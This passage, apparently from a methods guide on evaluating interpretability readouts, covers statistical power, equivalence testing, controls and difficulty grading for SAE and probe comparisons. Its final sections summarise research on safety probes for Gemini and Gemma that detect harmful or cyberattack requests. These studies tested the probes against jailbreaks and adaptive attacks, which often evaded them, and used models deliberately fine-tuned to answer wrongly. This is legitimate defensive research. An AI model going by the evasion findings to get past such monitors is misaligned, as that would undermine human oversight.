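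The other 27 metrics may be too noisy, or the variants may hardly differ in what those metrics measure. The four variants ranked in the same order on reconstruction error with every seed, so they do differ in some respect. But Karvonen and colleagues found that better reconstruction doesn't reliably bring better concept detection. Comparing very different methods is a useful first check, because if a metric can't separate those, a tie between similar ones means little. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 on four SAEs that Chanin deliberately made very different, compared with 0.08 on the similar variants.

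### How many test items a comparison needs

In the earlier worked example, the same advantage of method A over method B gave a gap of 23.1 points on the middling task and 1.1 points on the easy one. Suppose we want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the two methods answer separate sets of questions, each needs about

n = 7.85 · [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

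items, where p_A and p_B are the accuracies. That is about 66 items per method for the middling task and 1,500 for the easy one. When half of all guesses are right, as on a balanced yes-or-no task, the numbers rise to about 180 and 3,000.

Two methods with perfect scores on the same test can still have different error rates. A method with an error rate of e makes no mistakes on 200 items with probability (1 − e)^200, which is still 5% when e is about 1.5%. If two methods make no mistakes on the same 200 items, one could therefore have an error rate of 0.1% and the other 1.5%. Perfect scores do occur in practice, as on one of the news datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, where the methods had AUROCs of 1.000.

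If both methods answer the same questions, a paired test is usually more efficient. McNemar's test excludes the items that both methods get right or both get wrong, and compares b, the number that only A gets right, with c, the number that only B gets right. If the methods are equally good, each of these disagreements is equally likely to favor A or B. The two-sided probability that all disagreements favor the same method is 2 · (1/2)⁵ = 6.25% for five disagreements and 3.1% for six, so significance at the 5% level requires at least six.

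*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) applies this to an evaluation of language-model agents on 60 tasks per benchmark, where six tasks are 10 percentage points. The evaluation would have had a 7.9% chance of detecting a change that truly improved 5% of the tasks, and it would have needed 157 tasks to raise that chance to 80%. A significant difference is harder to get near a ceiling, because the weaker method has to make at least six errors that the stronger one avoids. A method with 98.2% accuracy needs about 330 items on average to make six errors, whether or not the stronger method avoids them. If the weaker method made only four errors, even a perfect score from the stronger one would not be significantly better.

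The benefit of pairing depends on how often the methods disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) shows that the smallest difference a paired test can detect at 80% power is approximately 2.80 · √(d/n), where d is the share of items that exactly one method gets right and n is the number of items. If A errs only on items that B also gets wrong, the easy task needs about 700 items instead of 1,500. If their errors are independent, pairing doesn't reduce the number needed. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) likewise found that power depends on agreement as well as on the size of the test set and the gap in accuracy. Across 40 pairs of language models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that pairing reduced the number of items needed by a factor of 1.33 to 5.39, with a median of 2.15.

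### Testing for equality

Failing to find a statistically significant difference doesn't show that two methods are equal, since a small enough test set will never show a difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about claims that compressing a model does almost no harm. It recommends declaring a margin m in advance and running two one-sided tests, one for whether the difference is above −m and one for whether it is below m. At the 5% level, both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −m and m.

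The choice of margin needs a reason. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compares linear and nonlinear probes across ten models, using correlation as the score and a margin of 0.03, twice the difference it allows among a model's best layers. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points for eight models at a ceiling because the next group of models is 30 to 48 points away. It also repeats the tests with margins of 3 and 7 points.

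Two scores can differ detectably and still be equivalent within a chosen margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, checks whether each model's accuracy in the two languages is equivalent within 10 points. Paired tests detected a difference for four of the twelve models, but it was at most 4.8 points, and all twelve passed the equivalence test.

Near a ceiling, an equivalence test can find two methods equivalent even when one is clearly stronger. The 1.1-point gap on the easy task is well inside a 3-point margin, although method A's underlying advantage is as large there as on the middling task. Equivalence is also easier to establish near a ceiling because the scores vary less. If two methods really are equal, a test with a 3-point margin needs about 340 items per method at 98.2% accuracy and about 4,800 at 50%. It is therefore better to test for equivalence on a task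 of middling difficulty, or at least to set the margin as a small share of the headroom.

A comparison with a known difference can show whether the test is sensitive enough. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares five ways of routing text through the parts of a language model. All ten pairs were equivalent within a margin of 0.03 in the model's loss, but only five pairs were equivalent within 0.02. A different kind of router had a loss 0.033 lower than the best of the five, with a 90% interval of 0.025 to 0.041, so the measurement could detect a difference about as large as the 0.03 margin.

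### Damaged methods and oracles

A researcher who has no comparison with a known difference can make one by deliberately damaging a method. A useful task has to rank the damaged version below the original. Chanin damaged a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B in two ways. One version had a shuffled decoder, so that each feature wrote another feature's direction. The other had random weights, adjusted to keep the same number of features active.

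| Test | Intact SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The intact SAE and the one with the shuffled decoder both score 0.858 on sparse probing, which is far from perfect. This is a real tie, because the probe uses only the encoder's output and the two encoders are identical. Damaging an SAE is therefore a useful test only if the damage affects a part of the method that the task uses. The random SAE gives a more informative comparison, because its accuracy falls to 0.744. Chanin notes that other researchers have reported random-feature baselines that match trained SAEs on sparse probing, so the random control is worth running on each new set of tasks.

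Chanin counts TPP as having passed both checks. But the intact SAE scored 0.046 with a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs, so the damaged SAE's drop to 0.004 is less than one and a half standard deviations. The intact score was already so close to zero that it had little room to fall.

Saved copies from earlier in training provide a series of weaker versions without extra training. Chanin scored four SAEs repeatedly as they trained on 1.5 billion tokens. Their TPP scores fell during training at every N of 50 or more, so the less trained versions looked better on this test.

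An oracle is the opposite control, a method that is perfect by construction and should rank first. Chanin built one from the synthetic model's true features, with their exact directions and activations. At N = 10, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even though the correlation between SCR and true quality among those 35 was 0.65. A metric can evidently rank imperfect SAEs fairly well and still rank a perfect one too low. At N = 500, the correlation was −0.64. Chanin recommends against using either SCR or TPP.

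Nobody can build a full oracle for a real language model, but a researcher can build a partial one by adding the true label to one method's inputs. That method should then reach the task's ceiling. If it doesn't, the problem is in the test labels or the scoring.

### Metrics that keep room near the ceiling

Accuracy ignores how confident a probe is. Log loss takes confidence into account by averaging −log₂ p over the test items, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the correct answer. Suppose two probes answer every item correctly, but one always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.999. Both have an accuracy of 1, but their log losses are 0.074 and 0.0014 bits per item.

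That difference may come from how the probes were fitted. When a linear probe can separate the training classes perfectly, scaling up its weights always lowers its training loss, so its confidence depends largely on the penalty on large weights. A fair comparison requires tuning that penalty for each method and calibrating the probabilities on separate data.

For detectors, recall at a low false-positive rate often separates methods with similar AUROCs. This recall is the share of positives a method finds when its threshold lets through, say, 1% of negatives. Suppose the scores for positives and negatives follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. If the means are three standard deviations apart, AUROC is 0.983 and recall at 1% false positives is 75%. At four standard deviations, AUROC rises only to 0.998, but recall rises to 95%. But the threshold depends on the few highest-scoring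 negatives. With 1,000 negatives, only ten score above it, so the estimate is noisy unless the test set is large.

Description length also takes into account how much training data a probe needs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine sending the labels of a dataset to someone who already has the activations. The sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one, at a cost of −log₂ p for each label. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end. The total is

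L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next one. A probe that needs thousands of examples to reach an accuracy of 0.99 pays for its early mistakes, while one that needs fifty pays little. In comparisons with random labels and untrained models, Voita and Titov found description length more informative and more stable than accuracy. It measures ease of learning as well as information, though. A probe on one SAE feature has far less to learn than a probe on the whole activation, and may have a shorter code for that reason alone.

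A metric that can still separate methods near the ceiling is useful only if it measures the right thing. In Chanin's comparison of very different SAEs, reconstruction error separated them best. Its spread between SAEs was about 14 times its noise, compared with 5 to 7 times for probing on 113 datasets. But reconstruction error doesn't measure whether a feature matches a concept.

### A null result on four probing tasks

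Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, changed how SAEs are trained and found a large effect on one measure and almost none on probing. In many language models, a few coordinates take extremely large values at certain tokens, so up to 99.9% of the variance in the activations lies along a single direction. SAEs trained with different random seeds reconstruct this direction from different sets of features. Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back to the SAE's output.

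They ranked the features of each SAE by how much removing a feature harmed the language model, and checked how many of the top 50 had a close match in an SAE trained with another seed. In the affected models, the share with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. They also probed for sentiment, topic and emotion on four datasets, using 20 SAE features at a time. Average accuracy changed by −0.31 to +0.95 points across eight models.

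Saturation doesn't explain the small change. Probes on 20 features of the standard SAEs had average accuracies of 74% to 81%, and probes on the full activations were 5 to 7 points better. Probes on 20 randomly chosen features reached only 45% to 49%, so the tasks also pass a damaged-method check. The test wasn't especially noisy either. Every 95% interval for the change lay within 1.4 points of zero, so all eight models would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 1.5 points. Two of the intervals excluded zero, which suggests a small real gain in those models. However, the intervals reflect only the choice of test examples, and 1.5 points is up to 30% of the gap to the full activations.

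There is also reason to expect a null result, because the probes may rarely have used the features that the new training method changed most. Removing the dominant direction from the full activations changed probe accuracy by less than 0.2 points, so that direction holds almost no information about these labels that the other directions lack. The features that rebuild it make up only about 1% of those in use, and Delisle and Tan chose each probe's 20 features by how much they revealed about the label. A test of whether a language model could describe what each feature responds to shows a similar pattern. On Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, the average AUROC of these descriptions rose from 0.551 to 0.732 for the 100 highest-ranked features, but went from 0.773 to 0.755 for 100 random ones.

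Some changes for single models and datasets were larger than the averages, ranging from −2.44 to +3.13 points. When the probes read only the last token instead of averaging over the text, accuracy on Pythia-160M rose from 55.9% to 61.8%, although most other models changed by less than a point. Repeating the last-token test with newly trained SAEs and other datasets would show whether the Pythia-160M gain is real.

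To test whether the null result depends on how the features were chosen, a researcher could fit the same probes on the 50 features whose removal does the most harm. A large gain from the new training method would mean that choosing features by their labels had hidden its effect. If the scores were still equivalent, and the full activations still did clearly better, the tie would be real for these labels.

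## Grading tasks and items by difficulty

Researchers rarely know before running the methods whether they will all score at a task's floor or all at its ceiling. Using tasks at several difficulty levels is safer because at least some levels are likely to leave room for scores to differ. A difficulty level is a group of test items that should be about equally hard according to a rule fixed in advance. The rule can be based on how researchers build the items, what resources they give the methods, how other methods scored, or a statistical model of many scores.

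### Levels by construction

The easiest approach is to build items that should get progressively harder. A researcher can add reasoning steps, combine concepts (as Chanin did to break the tie at k = 16), choose rarer or finer concepts, or make the negative examples more like the positive ones. For a detector of texts about basketball, the negative examples could be about cooking at the first level, tennis at the second and handball at the third.

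*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) grades difficulty by the number of reasoning steps. Its questions have the form "Who is the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of the instructor of" a named person, and probes try to identify the person reached after one, two, three and four steps. There are always 100 candidates, so chance stays at 1% and only the number of steps changes. Shallow layers handle the early steps and deeper layers the later ones, so even a good readout would do better on some steps than on others if it were fixed at one layer.

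Feature rarity is easy to vary in Chanin's synthetic model, where a few features are very common and most are rare. His SAEs have room for only a quarter of the features, so a test on increasingly rare features would get harder until every SAE scored at the floor.

The weakness of this approach is that the designer may be wrong about what is hard. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the answers of thousands of language models, and compared their estimates with the usual human measures. The number of reasoning steps had a rank correlation of 0.49 with difficulty in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but −0.08 in MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. Answer length had a correlation of 0.56 in MATH and −0.28 in MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. These figures are for answering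 questions, and the difficulty of reading a concept from activations may follow other patterns. It is worth checking, with a method outside the comparison, that scores fall from each level to the next harder one.

### Levels by resources

A researcher can also keep the test items fixed and give the methods less information. Kantamneni and colleagues did this with smaller training sets and flipped training labels. Another way is to limit a probe to 16, 4 or 1 SAE features. The test items and the errors in their labels are then the same at every level, so a change in score has to come from the change in information.

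The levels mean little, however, for a method that doesn't use the resource. The logit lens needs no training examples, so its score is the same whether the probes get two examples or two thousand. If it beats the probes at two examples and loses at two thousand, the comparison measures how much data a probe needs, not how hard the concept is to read. Small training sets also add noise, because the score depends on which examples the probe is trained on. Each level therefore needs several random draws.

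### Levels by reference methods

A third approach is to run some reference methods that aren't part of the comparison and group the items into levels by how many of these methods get each one right. With ten reference methods, for example, the levels might be items that nine or ten get right, items that six to eight get right, and the rest. Reference methods shouldn't be used to grade items they were trained on, so the researcher splits the items into, say, five parts and grades each part with probes trained on the other four. AUROC can't be computed for a single item, so the researcher has to grade items by whether each method's answer is right at a fixed threshold, or by the probability it gives to the correct label.

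Grading items by the reference methods' errors measures difficulty instead of assuming it, but it also puts mislabelled items in the hardest level. Suppose 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no items have the wrong label, and the reference methods all misjudge the same 5% of texts, whether or not the labels are right. They will appear to fail on about 48 correctly labelled items that are hard, and on about 48 mislabelled items that they judged correctly. Half of the hardest level would then be mislabelled, so a perfect method would score only 50% on it.

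*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports signs of this problem. The researchers removed the items that were easy for a given model. The stronger the model, the less human annotators had agreed about the remaining items. The researchers could not tell whether those items were mislabelled, ambiguous or just difficult, so it is worth reading the items in the hardest level before using them.

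### A fitted model of items and methods

Item response theory estimates the difficulty of the items and the strength of the methods together. In the two-parameter model, method i answers item j correctly with probability

p = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)),

where σ is the logistic function from the earlier worked example. The ability θᵢ is the method's strength. The difficulty bⱼ is the ability at which a method gets the item right half the time. The discrimination aⱼ > 0 sets how steeply success rises with ability around that point. The earlier example was the special case in which every item has a discrimination of 1.

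The information that an item gives about ability is

I = a²p(1 − p).

If ability rises by a small amount δ, the chance of a right answer rises by about a·p(1 − p)·δ, so the slope is a·p(1 − p). A single right-or-wrong answer has a variance of p(1 − p). Information is the slope squared divided by the variance, which gives a²p(1 − p). For a given discrimination, information is largest at p = 0.5, where ability equals difficulty and it equals a²/4. At p = 0.99 it is about 0.01a², so about 25 such items provide as much information as one at p = 0.5.

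Suppose method A has an ability of 0.5 and method B an ability of −0.5, and both answer three items. The last column gives the information at an ability of 0, halfway between the two methods.

| Item | a | b | A is right | B is right | Gap | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | −3 | 97% | 92% | 5 points | 0.05 |
| Middling | 1 | 0 | 62% | 38% | 24 points | 0.25 |
| Hard | 2 | 2 | 5% | 1% | 4 points | 0.07 |

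The variance of an ability estimate is about 1 divided by the total information of the items. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between A and B, a researcher needs about 64 items like the middling one, 230 like the hard one or 350 like the easy one. The hard item has twice the discrimination of the others, but its difficulty is too far above both methods' abilities for that to help. For two methods with abilities near 2, the hard item would be about ten times as informative as the middling one.

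Methods with the same accuracy can also have different fitted abilities. Suppose two other methods each get two of the three items right, but one misses the hard item and the other misses the medium one. Their fitted abilities are about 1.1 and 2.1, respectively, because the model weights each right answer by the item's discrimination. With only three items, the standard errors are about 1.2 and 1.0, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

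Many probing tasks are yes-or-no questions, where guessing changes which difficulty is most informative. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) discusses a four-parameter model that adds a guessing rate and an upper limit on success. If the guessing rate is 0.5 and the upper limit is 1, information peaks where methods get about 81% of items right, and the peak is only 0.09a². Accuracies on a balanced yes-or-no test should therefore be around 0.8, and even then the test needs almost three times as many items as one without guessing.

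### Uses in model evaluation

Researchers now use these models to choose benchmark questions for language models. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted the two-parameter model to the published answers of 102 language models on each of six benchmarks. They then tested saved copies of six other models from different points in training. After each answer, their procedure updates the ability estimate and picks the unused question that is most informative at that ability, so stronger models get harder questions.

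The table compares this procedure with two simpler ones, using 10 questions per benchmark. Rank error is the difference between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another that tests the same skill. Fluctuation is how much the score changes between successive copies of a model. Lower values are better for both.

| Procedure | Rank error | Fluctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, scored by accuracy | 20.0 | 29.0 |
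| Random questions, scored by ability | 14.1 | 18.2 |
| Chosen questions, scored by ability | 10.1 | 10.7 |

With 500 questions, the rank errors were much closer together, at 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3, but choosing the questions still halved the fluctuation. The method also helped near a ceiling. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the most likely continuation of a text, one model's accuracy stayed flat over the last 30% of its training while its estimated ability kept rising. Among 100 questions drawn from another benchmark, random selection included 0.75 mislabelled questions on average and the adaptive procedure included 0.01, because mislabelled questions tend to have low discrimination. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the same selection rule for safety tests.

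Adaptive selection is less useful for comparing readout methods. Scoring a probe on another thousand items takes almost no compute, and if each method gets different items, the researcher can't use paired comparisons. It is usually better to use the fitted difficulties to choose one fixed set of items that covers the range of the methods' abilities. Adaptive selection could still be worthwhile for steering, where a language model has to grade every output.

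### Too few methods to fit

Kordi and colleagues had answers from at least 4,354 language models for each dataset, but a comparison of probes, SAEs and lenses may have only four methods. Each item then has only five possible totals, from zero to four right answers, which is very little evidence for estimating two parameters. The data can't determine a finite difficulty for an item that every method gets right or every method gets wrong. Hofmann and colleagues point out that even with 102 models, the questions that none of them solved all end up with effectively the same maximum difficulty.

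Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, used simulations to measure how the number of respondents affects the error in the item parameters. The error fell in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of distinct respondents. By that rule, ten methods would give errors about three times as large as the 102 models did. They fitted the curve only from N = 100 upwards, so the rule may underestimate the error for ten methods.

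Difficulty estimates are least stable for items with low discrimination. The model fits a line cθ + β inside the logistic function, and the difficulty is −β/c, which can take almost any value when the slope c is close to zero. Slopes near zero are common in real data. Using more than 6,500 language models, Takayama and Shimizu found zero slopes for 121 of 270 questions in high school mathematics, compared with 5 of 193 in high school government and politics. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* adds that choosing items by their estimated parameters ignores how uncertain those estimates are.

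Takayama and Shimizu warn that repeated queries to one model reduce noise but don't count as new respondents. Refitting each probe with twenty random seeds is not a much better way to add them. Probes on different layers and different language models vary more, though they are still related. Using probabilities in place of right-or-wrong answers also helps. In the simulations, starting from 100 respondents with right-or-wrong answers, adding 50 with probabilities gave slightly better estimates of the item parameters than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. But the simulated probabilities were designed to be less noisy than right-or-wrong answers, and a probe's confidence depends on how it was fitted.

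A simpler remedy is to estimate fewer parameters. Kordi and colleagues used the one-parameter model, which gives every item the same discrimination. They sorted the questions by difficulty into ten groups of equal size and checked the groups on the Qwen3 models, which were not used in the fit. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest. In a comparison of four methods, a researcher can reduce the number of parameters further by estimating one difficulty for each constructed level, so that every estimate draws on hundreds of answers.

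### Pointwise usable information

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) presents a way to grade items without a population of respondents. It measures difficulty relative to a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes, because a text can contain information that some predictors can't use. For example, encrypting a film review preserves its information about whether the reviewer liked the film, but makes the answer much harder for any ordinary classifier to predict.

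The calculation needs two predictors from that family. One, g′, trains on inputs and labels. The other, g, trains on the same labels with an empty input ∅, so it can only learn how common each label is. For a test item with input x and correct label y, the pointwise usable information is

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y).

In a balanced yes-or-no task, the first term is 1 bit. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the item has a PVI of 0.93 bits and is easy. If the probability is only 0.25, the PVI is −1 bit because the input made the prediction worse. The average PVI over all items estimates the dataset's usable information. The researcher forms difficulty levels by sorting the items by PVI and dividing the list into groups.

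On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, PVI values from different language models correlated above 0.80. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, the correlations were only 0.40 to 0.65, so the difficulty grades there depend heavily on the model used. Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that some of the items with the lowest PVI were mislabelled, such as "Cynthia chewed." in CoLA, which was labelled "ungrammatical".

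For readout methods, the input x is the activation. To discount surface clues, a researcher can apply the conditional probing of Hewitt and colleagues to single items. This method trains one probe on surface features alone and another on those features plus the activation. The difference between the log probabilities they assign to an item's correct label measures how much the activation adds to the surface baseline on that item.

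Another option is to grade items without fitting a probe. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) estimates the usable information in each layer through the logit lens. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) likewise applies the model's own output step to each layer, compares the result with and without the question, and adds up the differences over a set of layers. It sums them because usable information can rise, fall and partly recover across layers. Either measure could be used to grade items, but it would be unfair in a comparison that included the logit lens.

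### Circular grading

A method will look worse than it is on hard items if its own errors help define "hard". Suppose methods A and B are each right on 80% of items and their errors are independent. If "hard" means the items that A gets wrong, A scores 0% on the hard items and 100% on the easy ones, while B scores 80% on both. A reader who saw only the hard items would conclude that B is far better, although the two methods are equally accurate overall.

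The same bias appears when the grader is merely related to the method under test. Phang and colleagues trained 18 language models and used each in turn to filter out easy test items. When the evaluated model and the filter were trained separately but started from the same base model, the evaluated model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The weakest models were already too near the bottom to fall far. The pattern was similar for items that people had written to fool a particular model. In two rounds of one such dataset, that model scored well below chance, while most of the others scored about at chance.

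Fitted difficulties and PVI can both depend on the methods being compared. With four methods in an item response model, each contributes a quarter of the answers that set the difficulty. Grading by the PVI of a linear probe puts linear probes at a disadvantage, and probably also sparse probes, which are linear probes on fewer features. Hofmann and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding their six test models and related models from the fit. In a comparison of readouts, the methods used to grade difficulty should likewise differ in kind from all the methods being compared, or at least include equal numbers of relatives of each.

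### Difficulty for the model and difficulty for the readout

A readout can fail because it is weak or because the language model never computed the concept. For example, a lens cannot show "Tchaikovsky" if the model worked out the composer's nationality without representing him, or never worked it out. Grading items by the number of reasoning steps changes both how hard the concept is to read and how hard it is for the model to compute.

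Results by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, show how quickly the first kind of difficulty grows with the number of steps in a question. He asked models questions that need two or three facts in sequence and didn't let them write any reasoning before answering. With filler tokens, meaningless text that gives a model more computation before it answers, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions.

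Suppose for simplicity that a model computes the intermediate concepts if and only if it answers correctly, and that it answers 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly. Those percentages are then the ceilings on a lens's score over all questions of each type. Lens A finds 90% of the concepts that are present and lens B finds 70%, so they score 54% and 42% on two-step questions, and 31% and 24% on three-step questions. The gap between them shrinks from 12 points to 7 because the model fails more often, even though both lenses work as well as before.

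Scoring the lenses separately on the questions the model gets right restores the gap to 20 points at both levels. The model must answer without writing down the steps, since a lens could otherwise pick up a name from the text. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) ensures this by asking for only the answer, such as the name of a city, and showing one example of a one-word reply.

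One objection to this filter is that it selects easy items. At Greenblatt's success rates, it keeps 60 of every 100 two-step questions but only 34 of every 100 three-step questions. Those 34 are probably the ones with the most familiar facts, so the three-step level becomes easier than intended. The filter also removes many of the items that would show the advantage of a method that is better at reading faint or unusual concepts. A milder filter keeps every question whose facts the model knows when asked about each one separately. It retains more hard items, but also some on which the model failed to combine the facts.

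A model can also reach the right answer by a shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States" because that country often appears near her name, without working out the year. The paper also excludes questions whose answer a model could guess without knowing whom they are about. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) observed a different shortcut during training. In an early stage, the final answer became probable in the model's layers before the intermediate concept had clearly formed, which suggests that the model had memorised whole questions. That evidence comes from the logit lens, however, so using it to decide which items are fair to the logit lens would be circular.

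A wrong answer doesn't show that the concept is absent, either. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) studied models after researchers had used two different methods to change one of their facts. In 25% to 56% of their errors on a set of two-step questions, the models answered with the intermediate concept, such as "Japan" when asked for a head of state. A lens that finds "Japan" in such a case is correct, but a researcher who keeps only items with right answers would discard it.

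A more direct check is to replace the suspected intermediate concept in the activations and see whether the answer changes to match. This doesn't rely on any of the lenses. In the same study, however, the model couldn't use a concept inserted after the middle layers, so a failed replacement at one layer is weak evidence that the model took a shortcut.

The second kind of difficulty is finding the concept, which can be hard even when the concept is certainly present. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) applies a tuned lens at every layer and at two positions, since the intermediate concept is strongest at different layers for different questions and models. Counting a hit at any of these places makes the task easier for a lens but also gives it more chances to be right by luck. A researcher can measure the effect of luck by scoring an unrelated concept in the same way.

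### Choosing a grading scheme

For a comparison of a few readouts, it is best to grade the items by construction and use two or three methods from outside the comparison to check that scores fall from each level to the next. Levels based on resources are worth adding only if all the readouts being compared use the resource. When there is no obvious way to build harder items, pointwise usable information is a suitable measure of difficulty, provided its predictor is unlike any of those readouts. A two-parameter model is suitable only with about a hundred distinct respondents or more. If the concept is an intermediate step in the model's reasoning, the comparison should report scores for all items as well as for those the model gets right. The levels should be fixed before any of the readouts are scored.

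## Building a harder test set and holding it out

A harder split is a held-out test set that is more difficult than the data researchers used to train and tune their methods. It can separate methods that all score near the top on the easier data. It also matches a practical need, because people often have reliable labels only for easy examples but want to use a readout on hard ones.

### Making the split

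1. Choose one dimension of difficulty, such as how closely the negative examples resemble the positive ones, and keep everything else as similar as possible to the easier data. If length, language and topic all change at once, nobody can tell which of them lowered the scores.
2. Write pilot items at several levels of difficulty and score them with reference methods from outside the comparison. Discard these items afterwards.
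3. Pick the level at which the reference methods score in the middle of the usable range, which is an accuracy of about 0.8 on balanced yes-or-no items. With 200 pilot items per level, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points, which is enough to rule out a floor or a ceiling.
4. Build the final test set from new items at that level. Write down the split, the metric and the planned comparisons before running any of the methods. Keep all variants of a text on the same side of the split, since a probe could otherwise recognise the text instead of the concept.
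5. Tune every method on the easier data only, and try the same number of settings for each. The layer, the way of combining tokens, the decision threshold and the number of random seeds all count as settings.
6. Score each method once on the harder set. Suppose a researcher tries ten equally good versions of a method there, and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the ten will score about 0.015 too high on average, an advantage that a rival with one try doesn't get.

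*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, gives similar advice for comparing SAE probes. It recommends keeping the model, layer, data split, labels and tuning budget the same, and varying only choices such as how the probe combines tokens and selects features.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested on nine kinds of data, five of which also appeared in training and only two in validation. Four kinds appeared only in the test: ordinary long texts, long texts containing attacks, existing jailbreaks (wordings that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse) and attacks found by automated search. No prompt appeared in more than one split. They drew the validation and test data from different distributions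 to avoid setting thresholds on the kind of data used for the final scores.

### From easy questions to hard ones

An early study of this kind, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023), separated the effect of difficulty from the effect of another change. It used 12 datasets of yes-or-no questions graded by difficulty. For addition, the grade was the size of the smaller number being added. The easiest quarter of each dataset counted as easy and the hardest quarter as hard.

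They then fine-tuned eight language models on each dataset to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. They trained the probes to identify correct answers on Alice's prompts, then tested whether the probes could still do so on Bob's prompts, where the model's own output was wrong.

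Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling it recovered, as in Garg's normalised score but with different limits. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's mistaken answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's prompts. The best method was a logistic regression that compares the model's activations after a "true" and a "false" answer. It recovered 89% of the gap when only the name changed, and 75% when it was trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones.

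On the hard questions, the floor averaged an AUROC of 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, which left room for methods to differ. The seven probing methods recovered between 54% and 75% of the gap between them. The best method's AUROC was about 0.79, only about 0.01 above that of the second-best, which recovered 72%.

In two of the datasets, the floor and ceiling were almost equal. On questions about capital cities the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, and on questions about authors both were 0.64. Dividing by such small gaps gave meaningless results, ranging from −23.80 to 5.38 on the author questions. Mallen and colleagues kept these values from dominating the overall figures by averaging the AUROCs across datasets before computing the share.

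They also tested each change by itself. When the name stayed Alice, training only on easy questions slightly lowered the scores on hard ones. That test is needed to tell how much of the shortfall on Bob's hard questions came from difficulty and how much from the change of name.

Kramár and colleagues studied a similar transfer in 2026, from short texts to long ones, because training on long texts cost more than ten times as much for similar results. Existing probe designs transferred poorly. A probe that averages over all tokens, for example, dilutes a 100-token harmful passage a hundredfold in a 10,000-token text. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, raised too many false alarms on long texts. A design that uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average did better, but generalising to the other new kinds of data also required varied training data. Even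 the best probes did little to stop attackers who adapted to them.

### A shifted set that stayed easy for the best method

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat model Gemma 2 9B. They expected SAE probes to generalise better than ordinary linear probes, because a probe on a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit accidental patterns.

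Smith and colleagues used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 test examples, with the test requests taken from different datasets than the rest. Some of the harmful test requests came with jailbreaks that the probes hadn't been trained on. The test set also included hard negatives, which lack the concept but closely resemble examples that have it. Smith and colleagues made these by putting harmful-looking text inside a harmless task, such as repeating it in capitals. The training data had hard negatives too, but with other tasks, such as counting words.

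The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the shifted test set. Most probes on a single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Probes on several features fitted it well and did nearly as well on familiar test data, but they did worse on the shifted set.

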